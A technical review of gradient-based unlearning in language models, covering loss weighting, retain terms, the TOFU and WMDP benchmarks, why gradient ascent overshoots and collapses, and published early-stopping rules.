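# Loss weighting and stopping criteria in gradient-based unlearning of language models

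## What gradient-based unlearning tries to do and how it is measured

Machine unlearning means making a trained model lose what it learned from some of its training data while keeping everything else. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) gives three reasons to do this in language models: a model may recite personal data such as social security numbers, reproduce copyrighted books, or help someone build a biological weapon. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also require deletion on request. A developer could remove the unwanted text and train a new model from scratch, but for a large language model that usually costs too much. Gradient-based unlearning is cheaper. It trains the existing model a little further with an objective that lowers the probability of the unwanted text, and the main difficulty is deciding how much further to train.

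A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

$$\ell(y \mid x;\theta) = -\log p(y \mid x;\theta) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i};\theta),$$

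where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Ordinary fine-tuning computes the gradient of this loss, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell$, with $\eta$ the learning rate. After enough steps the model gives the training answers high probability. Gradient ascent (GA), the simplest unlearning method, flips the sign and steps uphill on the text to be forgotten, so that the model's confidence (the probability it gives to a forget-set answer, or to one of that answer's tokens) goes down. The loss has no upper limit, and gradient ascent left running wrecks the model.

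Zhang and colleagues define the problem using two datasets and two models. The forget set holds the examples to be unlearned. The retain set is the rest of the training data, on which the model's behavior should stay the same. The reference model is the model before unlearning, trained on both sets. The retrained model is trained only on the retain set, and it is the ideal that unlearning tries to approximate without the computation retraining requires.

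In practice, nobody has the complete retain set of a large model, so researchers use a sample. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, split these samples into a neighbour set, close in subject to the forget set, and a world set of general knowledge. The neighbour set is the harder test because damage tends to appear there first.

### Two goals that usually agree

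Unlearning can have either of two goals for the forget set, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes influence removal from full removal. Influence removal, the classical goal, is to make the unlearned model behave as the retrained model would. Full removal is to erase the targeted knowledge as far as possible, so that the loss on the forget set ends up much higher than it was, while the loss on other data does not rise.

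TOFU, the benchmark described below, includes a question about the genre in which an invented author called Carmen Montenegro writes. The stored answer is that she "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that never saw her biography would still find most of that sentence quite likely, because the name is in the question, the phrasing is ordinary English, and historical fiction is a fair guess for a novelist. Under influence removal, those probabilities should fall to the retrained model's level and stop there. A model that gives "Historical Fiction" a lower probability than the retrained model does has overshot, and has arguably left a trace of the deletion. Full removal has no such target level. Lower probabilities are better until performance on retained data begins to degrade, so only that damage can mark a stopping point.

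This matters for judging loss weights and stopping rules because a method can stop too late for one goal and too early for the other.

The field has moved toward full removal as the goal, largely because a retrained model is usually unavailable. Qiu and colleagues still give "approximate the retrained model" as the standard definition, but they point out that full retraining is generally infeasible for language models and that outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data. They therefore restate the goal as a model that no longer memorises the forget set and preserves all other content. They also list the lack of a strict and consistent definition as an open problem. Wang, Zhou and colleagues adopt full removal for their own analysis and argue that the two goals mostly lead to the same ranking of methods. That claim is fair, though their results include at least one clear exception.

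### The objective and its retain term

Nearly all the methods in this literature minimise a sum of two parts, one for each dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{forget}}} \sum_i w_i\, \ell_f(y_i \mid x, y_{<i};\theta) \;+\; \lambda\, R(\theta).$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the forget loss on a single token, $w_i$ is its weight, $R$ is the retain term, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of retention relative to forgetting. The forget part is plain gradient ascent when $\ell_f = \log p$ and every token weight is 1. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, write the token-weighted objective in essentially this form, with the constant $\lambda$ absorbed into the losses. Some methods weight whole examples instead of individual tokens.

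For $R$ there are two common choices, and Yüce and colleagues still describe them as the typical ones. Cross-entropy is simply the ordinary prediction loss on retain data, so the model goes on learning the retain set while it unlearns the forget set. The alternative is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. At each position in a retain text it compares the current model's distribution $p_\theta$ over the next token with that of the reference model:

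$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_v p_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_{\text{ref}}(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the actual next token, and the model can lower it below the reference model's value by memorising the retain examples more strongly. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary and is smallest when the model's predictions match the reference model's, which is closer to the goal of keeping its behaviour unchanged. Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared the gradients of retain terms combined with negative preference optimisation. Both terms helped retention, but KL helped more, so they recommend it as the default. A third term, which keeps the model's internal representations close to their original values, behaved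 too erratically to be useful.

The order of the two distributions varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues and Wang, Zhou and colleagues put the current model first, as above, while *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) puts the original model first. The two orders penalise somewhat different errors. With the original model first, the penalty is steepest where the current model no longer gives probability to tokens that the original favoured.

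### TOFU: forget quality and model utility

Most of the evidence about loss weighting comes from experiments on the TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) benchmark. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for language models, and the tables in the survey by Qiu and colleagues list more papers that used TOFU than used any other benchmark.

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictitious authors, each as 20 question-answer pairs. They fixed attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions in advance, because a first attempt without them produced authors who were mostly born in the 1970s and wrote books about whispers and tides. They then fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's ROUGE-L recall, the share of the true answer that reappears in order in the model's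 answer, from 0.36 to 0.98. The three tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10% of the data).

Using invented authors makes retraining much easier. The model's earlier training contains nothing about them, so a retrained model can be made by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the same pretrained model on the retain set alone. (Maini and colleagues call this the "retain model", and in one place the "reference model", which elsewhere means the model before unlearning.) The setup is less realistic, however, because the benchmark supplies the exact forget and retain sets, and Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding those sets is a large part of the problem in practice.

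Forget quality is TOFU's measure of influence removal. It starts from the truth ratio. For each forget-set question, GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat a$ in the same format, and the ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The exponents correct for answer length. A model that has learned the biography gives the wrong answers relatively little probability, so its ratio is low. A model without this knowledge should give right and wrong answers about equal probability. The paraphrase prevents a model from scoring well merely because it has unlearned one exact wording.

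Maini and colleagues compute this ratio for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained model, and compare the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the resulting p-value. A high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the two models, and values above the conventional threshold of 0.05 count as meaningful forgetting. Without any unlearning, Llama-2-7B scored about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ on the 10% task.

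The p-value depends on sample size, and the 1% task has only 40 questions, against 400 for the 10% task. By the usual approximation, the p-value falls below 0.05 when the gap between the distributions exceeds about 0.3 with 40 questions, or about 0.1 with 400. The same threshold is therefore much stricter on the larger task. The test also ignores the direction of the gap, so a model that has forgotten too little and one that has overshot can get the same low score.

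Model utility measures how well the model performs on what it should still know after unlearning. Maini and colleagues compute three scores (the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE-L recall, and a truth ratio rescaled so that higher is better) on the retain set, questions about real authors, and questions about world facts. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting numbers, used because a single low score reduces it sharply. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80 and the harmonic mean is 0.08.

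Section 5 of the paper by Wang, Zhou and colleagues swaps the two definitions, describing forget quality as the composite score of general performance and model utility as the p-value. The results table and appendix B.3 use the names correctly, but the appendix describes the test as comparing outputs before and after unlearning, whereas TOFU compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. The results table gives forget quality as a logarithm. The values fit a natural logarithm, which puts the 0.05 threshold at about −3.0.

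### Extraction strength

Forget quality requires a retrained model, which rules it out for most real deletions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, left out such metrics for that reason and looked for one that works on the unlearned model alone. They settled on extraction strength (ES), adapted from earlier work on memorisation. One gives the model the question plus the first $k$ tokens of the true answer, lets it continue with its most likely token at every step, and finds the smallest $k$ from which it completes the answer exactly. Then

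$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{k_{\min}}{|y|},$$

averaged over examples. For an answer of 20 tokens, a model that needs no help scores 1, and one that needs the first 15 tokens scores 0.25. On the forget set ES should be low, on retain data high. Before unlearning, in the 1% task, Llama-2-7B scored about 0.80 on the forget set and 0.83 on retain data.

The argument for ES comes from an experiment in which Wang, Han and colleagues scored unlearned models on five candidate metrics, attacked the models, and scored them again. The attacks were jailbreak prompts, reading answers out of the middle layers, brief fine-tuning that brings the forgotten material back, and random noise in the target text. A trustworthy metric should rank the models in roughly the same order before and after an attack, so they measured the linear correlation between the two sets of scores. Across two models, three forget-set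 sizes and four unlearning methods, ES was the most reliable metric overall. Its advantage was clearest against fine-tuning and reading answers out of the middle layers.

ES is therefore the best of the five metrics, but it measures only verbatim completion. A model could fail to reproduce a sentence and still give the same fact in other words. Wang, Zhou and colleagues partly address this by also computing ES on rephrased answers. Yüce and colleagues cite 2025 work by Singh and others in which models that seemed to have forgotten information still revealed it when the question was paraphrased, and they follow its advice to test with paraphrases. ES on the forget set also can't detect excessive unlearning, which shows up only in the retain score, because a model that produces gibberish gets a perfect score of zero on the forget set.

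ES measures full removal, because the best possible score on the forget set is zero whatever a retrained model would have scored. In the exception mentioned earlier, the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, Wang, Zhou and colleagues report that a token-weighted variant of negative preference optimisation cut forget-set ES from 0.77 to 0.016 with model utility unchanged. Its log forget quality was −32.1, the same as before unlearning. The original method, without token weights, reached an ES of only 0.076 and lost utility, but its forget quality was better, at −10.0. Neither value is close to −3.0. The token-weighted model may have overshot the retrained one, but the p-value alone can't show whether it did. Wang, Zhou and colleagues favour the token-weighted variant because it retains more, and they leave open whether full removal or matching a retrained model is the better goal for language models.

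### WMDP

The other recurring benchmark in this literature is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The forget set is a separate body of papers and documents on the subject. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a set-up that uses Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. Unlearning succeeds if the model's accuracy is low on the biology and cybersecurity questions and preserved on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

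WMDP involves no fine-tuning on the hazardous knowledge beforehand and has no retrained model for comparison, so it measures only full removal. The best outcome is accuracy near chance, which is 25% on four-option questions. Once a model is guessing, the score does not show how much further the unlearning has gone.

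## Why gradient ascent goes too far

Gradient ascent minimises the negative of the prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{forget}}}\big[\log p(y \mid x;\theta)\big], \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{forget}}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x;\theta)\big].$$

Training lowered the prediction loss on these examples, so gradient ascent, which raises the loss, should roughly undo the training. Every example has weight 1 in the gradient, whether or not the model can still reproduce it. The prediction loss has no upper bound, so gradient ascent can keep raising it by lowering a probability from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-20}$, long after the model has stopped producing the text.

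A loss without a minimum doesn't have to cause a fast collapse, because a model can keep diverging forever at a slowing rate. Zhang and colleagues think some divergence is probably unavoidable in unlearning, and they attribute the collapse to the speed of that divergence. Two published accounts of what causes this speed seem at first to disagree.

### A constant push or an exploding one

Zhang and colleagues use a toy model, a linear classifier with $K$ classes. Class $l$ has a parameter vector $\theta_l$ and a score $z_l = \theta_l \cdot x$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_l = e^{z_l}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. For an example whose true class is $l$, the gradient of the GA loss with respect to $\theta_l$ is

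$$\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = (1 - p_l)\,x.$$

Once the classifier has forgotten the example, $p_l$ is close to 0 and the gradient stays close to $x$ however long the run continues. Each further step lowers the logit by about $\eta\lVert x\rVert^2$, so the total decrease grows linearly with the number of steps. In logistic regression, the parameters also provably move away from their starting point at a linear rate.

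Wang, Zhou and colleagues start from the chain rule. For a single token with probability $p$,

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

They call the factor $1/p$ the inverse confidence. It is about 1 for a token the model predicts with near certainty and 1,000 for a token at $p = 0.001$, so they argue that gradient ascent gives the most weight to the tokens that least need unlearning. If $\nabla_\theta p$ points even slightly in a direction that harms retained data, the factor multiplies the harm. When Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of TOFU, the inverse confidence passed $10^{17}$ at around step 30. They consider it the main cause of excessive unlearning.

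The gradient levels off in the first account, while in the second it has a factor that grows without limit. Both formulas are correct, but neither paper reconciles them. The derivation below is not from either paper and needs only the standard derivative of the softmax.

### Why the two accounts agree

Take one token with logit $z$ and probability $p$. The derivative of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit is

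$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p\,(1-p).$$

This is the part of $\nabla_\theta p$ that the second formula leaves unexpanded, and it contains a factor $p$. Multiplying by the inverse confidence gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{p}\cdot p\,(1-p) = 1 - p.$$

The $1/p$ cancels, and what remains is the factor in the first account. At three levels of confidence the numbers are:

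| Confidence $p$ | Inverse confidence $1/p$ | Sensitivity $p(1-p)$ | Push on the logit $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.000999 | 0.999 |

Between the last two rows, the inverse confidence grows a hundredfold and the push grows by 11%. The push never exceeds 1, but it doesn't shrink as $p$ falls, and at $p = 10^{-17}$ it is still just under 1. Ordinary training has the same factor $1-p$ and works because of it, since the push shrinks towards zero as the model learns a token and $p$ approaches 1. Ascent instead lowers $p$, towards the values where the push is strongest.

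A constant push can also make $1/p$ enormous. Lowering a logit by a fixed amount at every step divides a small probability by a roughly fixed factor, so $1/p$ grows exponentially. The figure of $10^{17}$ may also be less extreme than it looks, because the main text of Wang, Zhou and colleagues defines inverse confidence for single tokens, but the appendix that reports the measurement defines it for the whole sequence. A 50-token text has a probability of about $10^{-17}$ when its tokens average a probability of about 0.46, which is not a sign of a broken model. The cancellation also holds for whole sequences, since the gradient of a product of probabilities contains that product as a factor.

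Wang, Zhou and colleagues are still right that gradient ascent pushes hardest on the wrong tokens, those that already have low probability. A token with probability 0.001 gets ten times the push of a token with probability 0.9. Over a 50-token answer, the pushes sum to 0.5 when every token has probability 0.99, and to 45 when every token has probability 0.1. The run should therefore start slowly and then speed up, which fits the sharp worsening of the G-effect they observed between about steps 20 and 40.

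The derivation covers only the logits. In a deep network, the gradient on the parameters also depends on how strongly each parameter affects the logits, and that can grow during the run. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, analyse a feedforward network under gradient ascent. They also find that the gradient at the logits stays away from zero. They prove that if the logits grow without limit, then either the weights of the final layer do too, or, if the inputs to that layer are themselves unbounded, its gradient becomes arbitrarily large at some steps. Gradients can therefore explode through a mechanism other than $1/p$. However, the theorem describes what happens in the limit, while unlearning runs on TOFU last between a dozen and a little over a hundred steps.

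Gradient ascent can make a model collapse even when gradients don't explode. In their benchmark runs, Wang, Zhou and colleagues capped the gradient norm at 1 and used AdamW, an optimiser that largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient. Gradient ascent still reduced model utility to zero on the two larger TOFU tasks. A remedy therefore has to weaken the ascent as the model's confidence falls, which a cap on the gradient norm does not do.

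### The course of the collapse on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 32, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The 1% task has only 40 question-answer pairs to forget, so ten epochs amount to roughly a dozen updates. They evaluated the model after each update. Forget quality peaked at the sixth and then fell drastically.

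Forget quality rises and then falls because gradient ascent first moves the model towards the retrained one and then past it. A measure of full removal would not have this turning point on the forget set.

On the 5% and 10% tasks, forget quality also rose and then fell to exponentially small values, but its peak stayed below the 0.05 threshold. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the model only once per epoch on these tasks, or about every six updates for 5% and every twelve for 10%, so they could have missed a peak as brief as the one in the 1% task. The results therefore don't prove that gradient ascent never comes close to the retrained model on the larger tasks, but they do show that it would stay close only briefly. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict when to stop.

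Meanwhile, model utility dropped quickly towards zero. On the 5% task, the KL divergence between the model's answers and the reference model's also rose rapidly on questions about the real world, so the damage extended beyond the invented authors. The output turned into gibberish or repeated words.

The gradient on the other tokens may help explain the gibberish. An ascent step raises the logit of every rival token $v$ in proportion to its current probability $p_v$. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the target's probability can collapse either because its own logit falls or because others rise. If the target has probability 0.001 and some wrong token already has 0.9, the next step will lower the target's logit by 0.999 units and raise the wrong token's by 0.9. The step therefore strengthens whichever wrong token is already most likely, and nothing in the loss favours a fluent wrong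 answer over a meaningless one.

Later work found the same collapse in newer models. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that gradient ascent destroyed the utility of Llama-3 models within tens of steps in their TOFU tests. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), Qwen-7B reproduced planted strings about 87% of the time at the lightest unlearning setting and never at the three heavier ones. Successful unlearning would also stop the model from reproducing these strings, so the Qwen result is weaker evidence of collapse than a measured loss of utility.

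### Why a retain term does not cure it

Adding one of the retain terms from the general objective lets descent on retained data offset ascent on the forget set. This helps, but it did not prevent the collapse in the main TOFU experiments. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on the 1% task, the forget quality of gradient ascent peaked at the sixth step and then declined in the same way with or without a cross-entropy retain term.

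Wang, Zhou and colleagues used the KL term instead and report results for Llama-2-7B after five epochs. Utility fell from 0.63 to 0.54 on the 1% task and to zero on the 5% and 10% tasks. Extraction strength on retained authors fell from 0.83 to 0.43, 0.03 and 0.00 respectively. With batches of 16, the three runs last about 12, 60 and 125 steps, so the damage increases with the number of updates, as it would if the model drifted steadily. But the size of the forget set also increases, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

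One reason for the failure is that a retain term is weak until something has already gone wrong. Cross-entropy on a retained token with probability $q$ pushes its logit up by $1-q$. At $q = 0.99$ that is 0.01, while a forgotten token gets a push of nearly 1 in the other direction. In the worst case, where a single parameter moves both logits equally, the two forces balance when

$$\lambda\,(1-q) = 1-p.$$

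With $\lambda = 1$ this happens only when the retained token has become as improbable as the forgotten one. With $\lambda = 5$ the retained token settles at a probability of about 0.8. Real tokens share only some of their parameters, so the actual damage should be smaller, but the calculation shows how strongly the result depends on $\lambda$. Both sets of experiments gave the two terms equal weight, so they show that a retain term at that weight fails, but not how well a larger one would work.

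The KL term has a further weakness when the current model comes first in the divergence, as it does in both papers. If the model puts all its probability on a token to which the reference model gave $10^{-6}$, the penalty is $\log 10^6 \approx 13.8$, and it cannot rise any further for that token. Its gradient also vanishes as the model becomes certain. A model that has become confidently wrong on retained data therefore gets almost no correction, while the forget loss goes on rewarding lower probabilities without limit. (This argument and the balance above are again plain calculus on the published losses, not results from the papers.)

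The two datasets also overlap. Questions about one invented author look much like questions about another, and Yin and colleagues found that about 44% of the two-word sequences in the forget set of the 10% task also occur in the retain set. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) that even a simple correlation between the sets can make the method fail. They show that in logistic regression, combining descent and ascent moves the model progressively away from the retrained model and can leave it further away than the original model was.

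In practice, the retain sample is small compared with everything a language model knows, and parts of the model that the sample doesn't touch have no protection. A larger sample would not necessarily solve the problem, though. Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on a small synthetic classification problem with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples. Even with a retain loss that covered the whole retain set, the model drifted away from the retrained model's predictions on retained data. *UNO* (2025) reports a similar failure in image generation. After 49 updates of combined ascent and descent, a model trained on handwritten digits had forgotten every digit, although only the 1 was meant to be forgotten.

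Gradient ascent does not always go too far. Yin and colleagues applied it with a retain term to three sizes of Llama-3 and compared the results with retrained models, using the gap in log-probability between the correct token and the most likely incorrect one. At 8 billion parameters, the method overshot the retrained model and general utility collapsed. At the two smaller sizes, it removed less of the forget set than retraining did. Garg and colleagues trained small add-on matrices instead of the full model. Even with a retain term in the objective, the weights grew excessively, which they attribute mainly to the ascent term. They keep that term but pass the add-on weights through a bounded function, such as a sine, so that the weights cannot grow without limit.

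## Explicit rules for when to stop

The standard stopping rule in ordinary training is to hold out some data, measure the prediction loss on it during training, and stop when that loss reaches its minimum, because beyond that point the model is mostly memorising its training examples. Unlearning by gradient ascent has no such minimum, because the forget-set loss keeps rising. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learn while Unlearn*, add that the forget set is the training data in unlearning, which makes it hard to find a suitable validation set. The loss on retain data measures damage, but it is usually lowest before unlearning begins, so stopping at its minimum would mean not unlearning at all.

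Zhang and colleagues could tell that gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update only because they had a retrained model to compare against. In a real deletion, the developer has to guess how such a model would behave. The early stopping rules, published between 2022 and 2024, are mostly ways of making that guess.

### Memorisation scores at the level of unseen text

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied gradient ascent to three GPT-Neo models (125 million to 2.7 billion parameters) to remove passages of the Pile, the large text collection on which the models were trained. They considered a passage forgotten when the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen.

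They measure this with two scores. Memorisation accuracy (MA) is the share of a passage's tokens that the model ranks first, given the true tokens before them. Extraction likelihood (EL) measures how much of the passage comes out when the model writes freely. One cuts the passage at every position $t$ in turn, lets the model continue from there, and computes the share of $n$-token sequences in the continuation that also occur in the rest of the real passage:

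$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n} \mathrm{overlap}_n\big(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\, x_{\ge t}\big),$$

where $T$ is the length of the passage and $f_\theta(x_{<t})$ is the model's continuation. Jang and colleagues set $n$ to 10.

The thresholds are the average scores on 10,000 passages from the Pile's validation split, and unlearning stops when both scores have fallen to those averages. The developer chooses $n$ and the unseen text, and the model's own performance then fixes the numbers. These are the results for 32 passages at a time, averaged over five random draws, in per cent:

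| Model | EL before | EL threshold | EL at the stop | MA before | MA threshold | MA at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 30.9 | 4.99 | 1.0 | 77.4 | 29.94 | 27.4 |
| 1.3B | 67.6 | 5.68 | 1.9 | 92.2 | 33.27 | 30.4 |
| 2.7B | 70.4 | 5.53 | 1.6 | 93.4 | 34.02 | 31.0 |

Each batch held all 32 passages, so an epoch was a single update, and the runs took about 17, 14 and 11 updates respectively. The largest model's score on dialogue tasks, which measures word overlap with reference replies, fell only from 11.5 to 11.1, while the smallest model's fell from 9.4 to 2.6.

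Much of that collapse seems to come from the MA condition. When the runs stopped, EL was already at about a third of its threshold or less, so only MA had kept them going. Jang and colleagues also report an earlier stopping point, at which the passages became harder to extract than from OPT, a family of models trained on text with the duplicates removed. The 125M model reached this point after 11 updates, with EL at 3.7% (already under the threshold), MA at 50.1% and a dialogue score of 8.0. Over the last six updates, MA fell to 27.4% and the dialogue score dropped by 5.4 points, out of a total loss of 6.8.

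It isn't clear that MA should fall that far. The threshold is an average over all kinds of text, but some passages are predictable to any competent model. A standard software licence, for instance, contains stock phrases that a model would know from other licences. Pushing MA on such a passage below the general average makes it lower than it would be in a model retrained without the passage. An unusual passage, on the other hand, can meet the threshold while the model still has part of it memorized.

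A second weakness is that the definition applies to a single passage, but Jang and colleagues stopped when the average over the whole batch met the thresholds. A batch of 32 passages would have an average EL of 1.6% if 31 of them scored zero and the model could still produce about half of the last one.

The thresholds also don't limit how much unlearning damages the model. When Jang and colleagues unlearned 128 passages at once, benchmark accuracy dropped substantially at every model size. They then split the same passages into four groups of 32 and unlearned each group in turn until it met the thresholds, with almost no loss of accuracy.

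A fixed number of steps would be an even worse rule. Jang and colleagues ran ten epochs of unlearning on the 1.3B model with passages from each of eight domains. EL fell to zero for both emails and patent text, but average benchmark accuracy dropped by 0.4 points with emails and 4.5 points with patent text. For legal text, EL was still 12.1% after the ten epochs.

Researchers still use EL and MA to test forgetting, and *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches*, a 2025 survey, describes them that way. Tang and colleagues object that the scores used to decide when a run stops can't be the only ones used to judge the result. Any run that stops under the rule has, by definition, met the thresholds.

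### Perplexity at the level of shuffled text

Unseen text is harder to find when the target is a whole subject. In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) unlearned one part of the training data at a time from Llama-2-7B to learn what each part contributes to the model's abilities. Setting a threshold like the one above for Wikipedia's mathematics articles would require similar mathematical text that Llama had never seen. Outsiders don't know exactly what was in Llama's training data, so they can't be sure of finding any.

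Zhao and colleagues make a substitute out of the target text itself. They cut it into random pieces of between 1 and $n$ tokens, shuffle the pieces, and join them up again. The result has the same vocabulary as the original but hardly any of its meaning. They then measure the reference model's perplexity on it, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, and stop unlearning when

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\theta}(\text{target text}) = \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{ref}}(\text{shuffled target text}).$$

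On the mathematics articles, perplexity rose from 5.6 to 28.1, which means the typical probability of a token fell from about 0.18 to 0.036.

This threshold is probably too high if the goal is to match a retrained model. Shuffling destroys grammar along with the mathematics, and a model that had never been trained on these articles would still have learned English grammar. The developer's choice of $n$ also affects when unlearning stops, because shorter pieces preserve less of the original order and so raise the threshold. If the goal is full removal, overshooting matters less, provided that the model still performs well on everything else.

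Perplexity has another drawback when the method is gradient ascent. It is based on an average of logarithms, and a single extremely improbable token can dominate that average. Take a text of 27 tokens with a perplexity of 5.6. If one token falls to a probability of $10^{-20}$ and the other 26 stay exactly as they were, the perplexity of the text rises to about 29. The text would then count as forgotten, although the model still predicts nearly all of it as well as before. (This is arithmetic, not a result from the paper, and over a large corpus the effect would need many such tokens.)

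Zhao and colleagues' rule is the only one here that also monitors retained data during the run. They split a sample of other training text into a retraining set and a smaller development set. Whenever perplexity on the development set rises above its original value, they pause the unlearning and train on the retraining set until it recovers. The two phases alternate until the target text reaches its threshold. This in effect sets a damage budget of zero, but only on average over the development set.

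Damage in a particular subject can therefore go unnoticed. After the model unlearned mathematics, its perplexity on Wikipedia's physics articles almost doubled, from 5.5 to 10.6, and its perplexity on chemistry articles rose from 5.5 to 7.8. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works, because physics depends on mathematics. A retrained model might also be worse at physics, but without one to compare against, it is unclear how much of the increase is legitimate. They also describe history, psychology, law and linguistics as unaffected, although perplexity on the first two rose by 12% and 15%.

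### A turning point in image classifiers

One method for image classifiers has a signal that falls and then rises again, somewhat like a validation loss. In *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) use input sensitivity, which is how much a class's logit changes when the pixels of an image change slightly. They found that training makes the logit of an image's true class much more sensitive to that image than the other classes' logits. Their unlearning loss reverses this by lowering the true class's sensitivity on the forget set and raising that of a randomly chosen other class.

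As the loss went down in their test run, the sensitivity of the other classes first dropped and then recovered. Accuracy on retained images dipped slightly and recovered with it, and it came close to the retrained model's accuracy when the sensitivity was back near its original level. The rule follows this pattern. Unlearning stops once the sensitivity $s_t$ of the other classes has passed its lowest point and

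$$\frac{s_t}{s_0} > \delta,$$

where $s_0$ is its value before unlearning. The computation needs only the forget set, which is attractive when the original training data is no longer available. With a ResNet-18 network that had to forget one class of the CIFAR-100 image collection, accuracy on the remaining classes ended at 76.4%, against 76.5% for a retrained network.

If the recovery were a reliable marker, $\delta$ would always be close to 1. Cheng and colleagues instead set it separately for each task, from 0.68 for a collection of faces to 3.00 for forgetting rockets within a broader class. When they removed several classes one after another, they set it as high as 10. A developer with no retrained model for comparison would have little basis for choosing $\delta$, so the rule doesn't settle when to stop.

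Cheng and colleagues tested only image classifiers with at most a few hundred classes, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. A language model's input is also made of discrete tokens, so one would have to measure sensitivity on the vectors that represent them. We don't yet know whether the same dip and recovery would appear.

### Stopping one example at a time

A single stopping point for the whole forget set is a compromise, because some examples take longer to forget than others. When Jang and colleagues unlearned passages one by one, the runs ended at different times. Tang and colleagues therefore drop each passage from the forget set as soon as the model has forgotten it. They use the same GPT-Neo models and the same kind of Pile passages as Jang and colleagues. After each epoch, they give the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and compare its continuation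 with the real one using two scores. BLEU, a machine translation metric, measures the overlap in short word sequences. BERTScore compares the texts through another language model's internal representations, so it also detects paraphrases.

Tang and colleagues count a passage as forgotten when its BLEU score is below 0.01 and its BERTScore is below 0.3. They chose both thresholds from the distribution of scores. The BLEU threshold was easy to choose because no output scored between $10^{-78}$ and 0.0159. The BERTScore threshold is more arbitrary. The average score was above 0.7, and only 2% of outputs fell below 0.3.

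The whole run ends when the average scores over the forget set satisfy EL below 4.99% and MA below 59.94%. Tang and colleagues attribute these thresholds to Jang and colleagues, who did use 4.99% for EL with the 125M model but used 29.94% for MA. The 59.94% doesn't seem to be just a misprint, because the runs ended with MA between 48% and 56%. Jang's smallest model had about the same MA before its last six updates, which did the most damage, so the looser threshold makes it easier to preserve the model.

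Retention was good in these runs, with the 125M model's perplexity on held-out Pile text rising only from 20.1 to 21.6. It is hard to say how much dropping forgotten passages contributed, because the method also trains on similar documents and uses a KL term to keep the model close to the reference model. The ablation removes each of those two terms in turn but always drops forgotten passages. The retain terms seem to matter a great deal, since perplexity ended at 95.2 in a test with weaker retain weights and the same stopping thresholds.

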